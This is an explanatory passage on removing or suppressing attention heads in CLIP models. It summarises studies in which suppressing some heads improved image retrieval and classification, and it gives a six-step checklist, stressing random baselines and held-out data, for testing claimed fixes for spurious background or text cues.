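Forward-pass removal can also put a network into a state that no real image would produce. Rushing and Nanda advise against setting outputs to zero, which changes the length of the final vector most. They suggest holding the normalization fixed or changing only selected paths. Replacing a head's direct contribution in CLIP does both, so it measures more cleanly what the head adds to the output but is a poorer guide to how the whole network would behave without that head.

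### Removals that improve the model in general

Some heads make CLIP worse even when no particular cue is involved. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches for such heads without labelling them. The method multiplies a head's attention to the image patches by 0.1, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. If the class token gave 80% of its attention to the patches and 20% to itself, the patches' share would fall to about 29%. The change happens during the forward pass, so it also affects later layers.

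They first suppressed one head at a time in a Chinese version of CLIP with 144 heads and measured how well the model matched captions to images. They used mean recall, which averages the shares of captions whose correct image ranked in the top one, top five and top ten results. The best single removal raised mean recall by 1.2 points, from 79.9% to 81.1%, and the worst lowered it by 3.7. For 34 of the 36 heads in the first three layers, removing the head changed mean recall by no more than about 0.2 points.

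Lin and colleagues then used about 1,000 image-caption pairs to search for sets of heads to suppress together. One version of the search repeatedly recombines and mutates the best sets found so far. It suppressed 28% to 40% of all heads, depending on the model. The table shows this version's results for OpenCLIP models.

| Task | Model | Intact | Heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding images for captions (MS COCO), mean recall | ViT-L | 63.7% | 66.1% |
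| ImageNet classification | ViT-L | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| Finding natural images (ReCoS), right image ranked first | ViT-B | 74.8% | 77.4% |
| Finding images of computer code, right image ranked first | ViT-B | 27.7% | 20.3% |

For ImageNet, the researchers repeated the search with 500 ImageNet images added. The loss on images of code suggests that the suppressed heads hurt performance on ordinary photographs but helped with other images.

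These results make random baselines essential. If suppressing a third of the heads can improve a model on several tasks, a rise in worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the removed heads carried information about the background. A random set can include harmful heads, which may be one reason random removals also helped on Waterbirds.

The number of random sets also affects how strong the evidence is. Gandelsman and colleagues compared their location heads with the best of five random sets. If the location heads were no better than a random set, they would still come first one time in six. They came first in all three models, which would happen by chance about one time in 216 if the models were independent. With 19 random sets, the probability of coming first by chance in a single model would be 1 in 20.

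### A checklist for a claimed fix

1. Check that the model relies on the cue before any removal. Changing only the cue in the image, by painting over lettering or swapping a background, should change the model's answers.

2. Look for the accuracy of every group. The worst group can improve while another gets worse, as waterbirds on water did when Gandelsman and colleagues removed the location heads. A real reduction in the cue's influence should also narrow the gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds for both kinds of bird.

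3. Compare the result with several random removals of the same number of heads from the same layers, as Yasser and colleagues did for gender. If the researchers searched through many sets to find theirs, the random sets need a similar search.

4. Make sure that the researchers chose the heads on separate data. When Lin and colleagues suppressed every head whose removal had helped individually, mean recall rose by 2.6 points on the images used to choose the heads, but only by 1.5 on the test images. In their larger searches, the score on the search data kept rising after performance on other images had levelled off.

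5. Test the same heads on a second dataset with the same cue. CounterAnimal, where removing location heads lowered accuracy, is an imperfect choice because it contrasts different backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also found that CLIP models still did worse on its hard photographs after the background had been replaced with grey, so backgrounds alone can't explain the difference. Photographs of other animals on water and on land would be closer to Waterbirds.

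6. Test the model on a task that needs the removed property, such as naming the scene after removing location heads or reading a sign after removing text heads. A large drop supports the label and shows what the fix costs. If accuracy on this task stays the same, other components probably still supply the information, and the cue may still be able to mislead the model.
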